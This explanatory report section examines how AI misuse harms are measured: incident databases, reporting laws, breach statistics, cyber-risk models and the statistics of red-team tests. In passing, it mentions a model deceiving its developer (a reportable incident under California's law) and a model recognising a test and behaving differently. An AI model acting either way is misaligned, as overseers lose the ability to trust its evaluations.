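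Two databases together could give a better estimate of the total number of cases than either one alone. Booth reports that Simon Mylius, a researcher at MIT FutureTech, is working with the AIID on a framework that borrows techniques from disease surveillance. One technique epidemiologists use to estimate a total is to compare overlapping lists. For example, if one database has 200 cases of deepfake fraud, another has 300, and 60 cases are in both, the second contains 30 per cent of the first's cases. If it also contains 30 per cent of all cases, there are about 1,000 in total. This calculation assumes that a case in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second, but the AIID and the OECD both depend on the news. A widely reported case is likely to be in both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

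### From about 25 cases to about 200

The eightfold figure comes from MIT's classification of the AIID's entries. Booth doesn't give the starting number, but other figures suggest roughly what it was. An earlier version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* attributed 57 per cent of incidents in 2025 to malicious actors. That would be about 206 of the year's 362 incidents, which implies a starting number of about 26. Hoffmann counted 279 new incidents by October 2025, and the same calculation with that total gives about 20.

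Because the starting count is so small, a few omissions can greatly change the measured increase. If a database recorded a rise from 25 cases in 2022 to 200 but had missed 15 cases in 2022, including them would turn an eightfold increase into a fivefold one. Even well-known cases could have been missed, because before ChatGPT made AI a common topic, a journalist might have called a faked celebrity advertisement a scam without mentioning AI.

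However, increased scrutiny of AI in general can't easily explain the whole increase. Total incidents rose about three and a half times between 2022 and 2025, so malicious uses grew much faster than the rest, and reports of discrimination by AI fell in 2025. Misuse probably did grow faster than other problems, and journalists probably also became especially interested in it. Cheap tools for faking video and voices spread during these years, and Hoffmann warns that the AIID over-represents cases that grab attention or fit current debates. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* wisely presents its results as changes in media coverage.

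The language model that sorts the entries adds some uncertainty. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two human experts independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models matched the experts' agreed answers at least as well as the experts had matched each other, but the experts agreed so little on severity that this is weak evidence of accurate severity ratings. Ten incidents are also too few to show whether the model classifies incidents from 2022 and 2025 equally well. Severity ratings affect a misuse trend less than risk categories do, but they matter a lot for any claim that serious harm is rising.

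MIT's figures can also mix harm with exposure. One of its charts counts incidents in which more than 1,000 or 1 million people were "either harmed or exposed to risk." MIT found that high-severity incidents exposing more than 1 million people to risk increased sharply in 2024, but the number of people harmed may not have increased similarly.

### Incidents per user, per person and per mile

A rising count can go with a falling rate. Suppose recorded incidents double in a year while the number of AI users quadruples.

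| Invented example | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 200 |
| AI users | 200 million | 800 million |
| Incidents per million users | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| People whom criminals could target | 5 billion | 5 billion |
| Incidents per billion potential targets | 20 | 40 |

Incidents per user fall by half, which would be good news if the incidents harmed users themselves, as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. For misuse, users are often the wrong denominator, because many victims have never used the tool that harmed them. An additional 600 million people using chatbots for homework does not make a pensioner any safer from a voice-cloning scam. The risk to potential victims has doubled. Incidents per user can still help a company judge how often people abuse its product.

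The OECD instead measures incidents as a share of all AI news and reports that this share has fallen. This helps correct for growing press interest in AI. But AI news also covers product launches and stock prices, so the share can fall while the number of victims rises.

Surveys do not rely on journalists to report incidents. In a survey by the AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey, 8 per cent of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. This suggests that incidents became more frequent at affected organisations but did not spread to a larger share of organisations. However, the survey is weak evidence about misuse because it covered businesses and not the public.

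Aviation shows the value of good exposure data. The AI Incident Database notes that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The raw number of deaths would hide much of that improvement because people now fly much more. The calculation works because airlines record their traffic, crashes are hard to hide, and most of the people at risk are the passengers whose miles are counted.

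AI incident databases resemble the reports that doctors and patients send to drug regulators about suspected side effects. Those reports can reveal a new danger, but they don't show how common it is, because many cases go unreported and the reports don't include the number of people who took the drug. Researchers can get that number from prescription records, but they also need to know how often people who didn't take the drug had the same symptoms. Nobody has the equivalent figures for fraud attempts with and without AI.

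### What the new laws require

Legal duties to report incidents could make the count less dependent on journalists. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table covers the EU AI Act's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Act has separate rules for other systems.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
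|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A "critical safety incident", such as catastrophic harm, or loss of control that injures someone | A critical safety incident, on a definition close to California's | A "serious incident", such as a death, or serious harm to health, property or infrastructure |
| Must harm have occurred? | Usually, but not if a model deceives its developer in a way that greatly raises catastrophic risk | Largely as in California | Yes |
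| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the public will see | Yearly anonymised totals, from 2027 | Yearly reports from a new state office | No routine publication of individual reports |

These laws will leave out most of the misuse in the databases. Under California's law, a risk is catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. Arup's loss of about $26 million was far below the damage threshold, and the GTG-1002 break-ins caused no known deaths or injuries. Booth also says that only the most serious incidents qualify in California and the EU. AI-assisted fraud could therefore increase greatly in a year when California receives no reports.

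The duty also falls on developers, who may never learn what a criminal did with their model. According to Booth, the developer is unknown in more than a third of the AIID's incidents since 2023. When a scam video spreads on Facebook, the public learns which platform carried it but rarely which tool made it.

New York's shorter deadline should help officials respond quickly, but a company is less likely to know within three days what happened and whether AI caused it. Counts based on early reports will therefore need correcting. In California, anonymised totals will also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether an incident is already in the AIID or to check how much AI contributed to it.

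### The 830 breach reports in Japan

Japan's privacy law requires organisations that suffer a breach to report unauthorised access to personal data, even if they only suspect a leak and nobody has yet misused the data. The breach need not have harmed anyone or shown any sign of AI. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026).

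830 ÷ 16 ≈ 52 reports a day in October

200 ÷ 30 ≈ 7 reports a day, at most, in the spring

The daily rate rose at least sevenfold. This is much better evidence of a real increase than the AIID's eightfold rise in malicious uses, because companies have to report whether or not journalists are interested, and the AIID's rise started from only a couple of dozen cases in a whole year. But some of the 830 reports may stem from the same attack. If hackers break into one firm that stores data for 100 clients, many of those clients may have to report. Companies may also have looked harder for intrusions after hearing about other attacks.

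Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. The timing supports this, since British officials saw AI-assisted attacks rise from September. But a sudden increase could also come from a newly discovered flaw in software that many Japanese companies use, and a report of unauthorised access doesn't by itself show what tools the intruder used.

As with ransomware, investigators could examine random samples of cases, here from both periods. Suppose they found traces of AI in 10 per cent of the spring breaches and 60 per cent of the October ones. Breaches without such traces would still have risen from about 6 a day to 21. Either the investigators had missed a lot of AI use, or something else was also driving the increase.

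## Risk models that turn capability into expected losses

Incident counts depend on someone noticing an event and reporting it. Risk models instead start with what an AI system can do in tests and estimate how much damage attackers might do with it in a year. The most detailed ones so far concern cyberattacks, where there is at least some data on losses.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda explain why a model's test score isn't enough to assess risk. Risk assessment normally involves identifying a hazard, then estimating how often it will occur and what its consequences will be. Someone who writes a set of hacking tasks for a model has chosen a hazard. The model's score helps a little in estimating frequency, since attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that works reliably. But it doesn't show whether the tool would save them money or get past existing defences, and it provides almost no information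 about consequences.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda give a cautionary example from image recognition. In 2013 researchers described how tiny, calculated changes to a picture could make an AI system misidentify it, and other papers have since cited their work more than 18,000 times. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda noted a striking absence of documented cases in which attackers had used the technique to cause harm. People who wanted to fool a camera did simpler things, such as wearing a mask.

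A benchmark may reward the wrong skill. The researcher Cormac Herley has argued that scammers write emails that most people will recognise as scams so that only the most susceptible reply. If so, a test of how convincing a model's emails are could give low scores to the emails some scammers want.

### One row of a $67.9 billion estimate

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries to supply the missing frequency and consequences. It sorts attackers into five tiers, from AT1 (unskilled people who attack in bulk) to AT5 (states), and divides the world's cybercrime into ten pathways, such as password phishing and the sabotage of infrastructure. Each pathway has a yearly number of attempts, a success rate and a loss per success in a world without AI. The calculation then adds the extra attempts that AI makes possible:

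added harm = baseline attempts × extra share × success rate of extra attempts × loss per success

One of the AT3 pathways is ransomware and similar break-ins at large companies. For attackers with a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, the row reads:

50,000 × 10% × 60% × $4 million = $12 billion a year

AI thus adds 5,000 attempts, of which 3,000 succeed.

| Input | Value | Basis |
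|---|---|---|
| World losses from cybercrime without AI | $500 billion | Outside researchers' estimate from surveys and security spending |
| Attempts without AI | 50,000 | Assumed, to fit the total |
| Success rate without AI | 50% | Assumed, to fit the total |
| Loss per success | $4 million | Assumed, to fit the total |
| Extra attempts due to AI | 10% | Assumed |
| Success rate of extra attempts | 60% | Measured in a simulation, assumed to hold outside it |

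The last number is the only measured one specific to this row. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten runs, and the calculation uses that rate as the success rate of real criminals against real companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* acknowledges that the simulation doesn't directly measure success in real cybercrime.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the result a long way.

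| Change to the row | Added harm |
|---|---|
| None | $12 billion |
| Success rate of 26%, about the lowest that six in ten allows | $5.2 billion |
| Success rate of 88%, about the highest | $17.6 billion |
| Success rate of 8.4%, from multiplying the steps of an attack | $1.7 billion |
| 1% more attempts instead of 10% | $1.2 billion |
| Existing attackers also improve, from 50% to 60% | $32 billion |

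The same paper also estimates the success rate by multiplying the probabilities for each step of an attack, which gives 8.4 per cent. The two methods are meant to estimate the same quantity, but their results differ sevenfold, which the paper leaves as an open question. The lower figure is also far below the 50 per cent success rate that the row lists for attackers without AI. If 8.4 per cent is closer to the truth, that baseline rate is probably too high as well, and some other number would have to rise to keep the total at $500 billion.

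The last change in the table matters because the row includes only extra attempts. Gangs that were already attacking large companies would presumably use AI too. If AI raised their success rate by 10 percentage points, they would succeed 5,000 more times a year, which would add $20 billion in expected losses.

The ten pathways total $67.9 billion a year. Of this, $49.65 billion comes from the two lowest tiers, through phishing, common malware, email fraud and ransomware against small firms. Those estimates don't use the result of the simulated attack, so a model that failed all ten runs would still appear to add about $49.9 billion. Nearly three quarters of the total therefore comes from assumptions about ordinary crime, mainly that AI increases the number of attempts by 10 to 20 per cent.

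This weakens the paper's comparison with $1 billion, the figure in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. The expected losses from a model that never completed the simulated attack would exceed that limit about fifty times over, so the limit can't separate more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. California's figure also applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly sum made up mostly of small crimes. The paper acknowledges both points, and its proposed safety threshold doesn't depend on the dollar calculation, since it would require companies to strengthen their safeguards once a model could complete the simulated attack at all.

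The total also scales with the $500 billion baseline, whose 90 per cent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At those bounds, the added harm would be $13.6 billion or $135.8 billion. The calculation leaves out any benefit to defenders, which would reduce the total. For example, if defenders' use of AI prevented half of the added harm in the two lowest tiers, the central total would fall to $43.1 billion.

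### What a clean safety test can prove

The $67.9 billion applies to a model that anyone can use online. For other kinds of release, the calculation multiplies the harm in each tier by an exposure factor. The factor is 2 if people can download the model. If only vetted customers can use it, the factor is between 0.001 and 0.09, and the total falls to $0.32 billion. Whether a release looks acceptable depends on these factors, which are assumptions with no cited source.

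Developers could replace them with measurements of how often safeguards fail. Red-team tests, in which people or programs try to make a model produce something harmful, are one common kind of evidence. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a test that elicits no harmful answers should change anyone's mind.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to either 1 in 1,000 test prompts or 1 in 2,000, and a tester considers the two equally likely. The tester sends 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test called AdvBench, and gets no harmful answers. The worse model would produce that result 59 per cent of the time and the better one 77 per cent. The ratio is

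0.999⁵²⁰ ÷ 0.9995⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

so the tester's probability that the model is the worse one should fall only from 50 to about 44 per cent. With harm rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same clean result would lower it to about 7 per cent. Clean tests are therefore good evidence against common failures and poor evidence against rare ones. To make the ratio as low as 0.1 for the rarer failures, the tester would need about 4,600 prompts, and the number grows tenfold each time the harm rate falls tenfold.

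A more skilful test can be more informative than a longer one. In Kaur's illustration, a team could break an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one only one time in ten. A single failed attempt by that team to break a model is as informative as roughly 4,400 of the prompts in the first example. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which may not be true if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. It also covers only harmful answers, and several more steps must follow before such an answer leads to a victim being harmed.

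### Nine experts and fifty estimates

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* takes some of its step-by-step probabilities from a project led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model has four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. The chance of success is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of success at each step of the attack, such as getting into a network and moving between machines.

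The researchers first estimated every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help, using records mostly from before criminals widely adopted AI. They then linked the factors to two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws that a model has to find, exploit or fix. For a ransomware attack on a small firm, experts saw five tasks of increasing difficulty from the relevant benchmark. They estimated each factor assuming that attackers had an AI that could do a given task and all the easier ones.

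An expert might say that attackers get through a certain step 30 per cent of the time without AI, 35 per cent with an AI that can solve the easier puzzles in a benchmark, and 50 per cent with one that can solve every puzzle. When a new model comes out, its benchmark score determines which probability goes into the calculation. The calculation therefore relies on the expert's judgement to connect test results to real attacks, and the benchmark alone can't show whether that judgement is right.

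The ransomware model has ten factors, so each expert had to make as many as 50 estimates, each with a range and a level of confidence. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine experts gave their estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. A computer drew thousands of possible values from the experts' ranges and combined them into a distribution of yearly losses.

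Murray and colleagues used human experts in this way for only one of the nine models. For the others, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. On the ransomware model, where they could compare the two methods, the AI's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the AI's.

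Moderate disagreements can easily produce a gap of that size, because the model multiplies the factors. If one person's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each twice another's, and the success rate is a quarter higher, the final loss is ten times as high. Errors also compound within the chain of steps. In the chain that gives 8.4 per cent, seven steps have probabilities from 50 to 90 per cent. If each probability were a tenth higher than its estimate, the attack would succeed about 16 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often.

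The researchers had no suitable benchmark for social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so they used scores on technical tasks to estimate AI's effect on phishing too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* rejected Cybench as an indicator because AI models already scored about 93 per cent on it. A risk model based on Cybench can therefore register little further progress.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the calculations showed that the best AI of late 2025 raised expected losses. This only modestly supports the view that AI helps attackers, because the people and the language model supplying the estimates probably believed it already. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

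### A probability as the threshold

Jackson, Raman and colleagues propose using such calculations to decide when a risk has become intolerable in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper from the University of California, Berkeley. They criticise companies' thresholds for relying too heavily on capability tests and narrow scenarios, and for drawing little on evidence from real attacks. They argue that a threshold should be a quantity, so that people can tell when a model is approaching it. For instance, a government might require an audit once the probability that AI adds $1 billion a year to phishing losses exceeds 10 per cent.

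The Berkeley proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which others. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but to follow the steps of an attack and estimate losses. The Berkeley proposal covers the wider system, including defences, and estimates the probability that a threat has crossed a threshold. Its worked example, phishing, separates AI's effects on message content, choice of targets, attackers' infrastructure, attack volume and countermeasures.

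Such a network can take in new evidence as it arrives. Suppose analysts think there is a 30 per cent chance that AI has pushed phishing over a threshold. Then a year passes in which recorded phishing doesn't rise. If they would expect such a year 20 per cent of the time with the threshold crossed and 60 per cent of the time otherwise, the new probability is

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 12.5%

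The arithmetic is reliable, but someone has to supply the 20 and 60 per cent figures, and large networks need many more such numbers. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of those influences, unless the analysts simplify the model.

### No losses to check against

Nobody has validated an AI risk model against past events, as an insurer can do by comparing a flood damage model with decades of floods, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a September report on a workshop of 22 experts. People from both the SaferAI and Berkeley projects wrote the report, so this finding applies to their own models. The catastrophes that the models are meant to anticipate haven't happened, and records of smaller attacks seldom show what AI contributed. The report predicts that validation will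 get harder, because attacks without AI will become harder to find, leaving no baseline for comparison.

It would be hard to tell from total losses whether the predicted $67.9 billion increase had occurred. That increase is about 14 per cent of a $500 billion baseline, but the true baseline could be anywhere from a fifth of that to twice as much. Losses recorded by the FBI also grew by 26 per cent in 2025 alone, for many reasons.

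Individual inputs are easier to check. The row for large companies implies 25,000 successful break-ins a year without AI. The table behind the claim about 80 per cent of ransomware listed 2,811 attacks in 2024 by ten of the best-known groups, about a ninth as many. The row could still be right, because it also covers other groups and break-ins without ransomware, and many victims never become public. But the gap is wide enough that anyone using the row should explain it.

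Experiments can test other inputs. The workshop report suggests comparing a risk model's estimates with uplift studies of novice hackers. Such a study could show that the experts' estimate for one step was far too high, but it could not confirm the number of attackers or the damage they do.

### Using numbers that may be wrong

Expert estimates can be precise without being accurate. In the SaferAI study, people who saw a baseline of 30 per cent may have anchored on it, adjusting it slightly instead of asking whether it was plausible. The researchers also suspected that showing the tasks together encouraged people to give steadily rising answers. One expert gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty, and another gave a figure that was a third of the baseline. In the biology trial, one of the few cases where forecasts could be compared with a result, forecasters greatly overestimated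 how many novices with AI would finish.

Using language models in place of experts is cheaper but circular, because the systems being assessed help to assess themselves. Agreement among SaferAI's five simulated experts is also weak evidence that they are right, because all five were the same model.

Another objection is that most of these calculations describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, although people adapt. If AI made ransomware more profitable, more gangs would take it up, and losses could grow much faster than predicted. Growing losses would also lead companies to buy better backups and police to work harder to catch the gangs, so the total could end up lower than predicted. Modellers can add such reactions, but each one needs more estimates. Most models also treat their inputs as independent, though an AI that is good at breaking into a network is probably good at moving around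 inside it. Jackson and colleagues point out in the workshop report that even ten inputs have 45 possible pairwise relationships.

Experts could instead estimate the total loss directly and allow for these reactions in their heads. That may sometimes be more accurate, but two experts who gave very different totals would not know whether they disagreed about the number of gangs, the quality of defences or the meaning of the question.

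As with Deloitte's $40 billion fraud forecast, someone could also easily quote the $67.9 billion as a finding about what AI costs the world each year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns against basing a release decision on its numbers without independent validation. But it also concludes that, for the most advanced models, public access is above the acceptable range and only internal use is clearly below it, and hurried readers may remember that conclusion but miss the warning.

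The main reply is that every policy depends on estimates of this kind, including the decision to do nothing. A company that publicly releases a model that can hack has in effect judged the added harm acceptable, even if it never wrote down a number. Writing the number down lets other people find mistakes in it, which they can't do with a statement that a model provides "significant" help. For example, readers can see that the $12 billion row depends on a simulated network and an assumed 10 per cent rise in attempts, and can replace either with something better.

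This is a good argument for publishing the models, but a weaker one for relying on their totals. For some decisions the total may not matter much. If several models' loss estimates differ tenfold, but in all of them guarding against stolen passwords prevents more harm than filtering emails, a company can act on that ranking. A legal limit of $1 billion, however, requires a total that is roughly right.

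Modellers would be more likely to correct their models if they published predictions that could be proved wrong within a year. SaferAI, for example, could estimate, with a range, how many small firms in a particular country ransomware gangs will break into in 2027, then compare the estimate with a later survey of firms. A wrong estimate would not show which input was at fault, but separate predictions for the number of attempts and their success rate would narrow it down.
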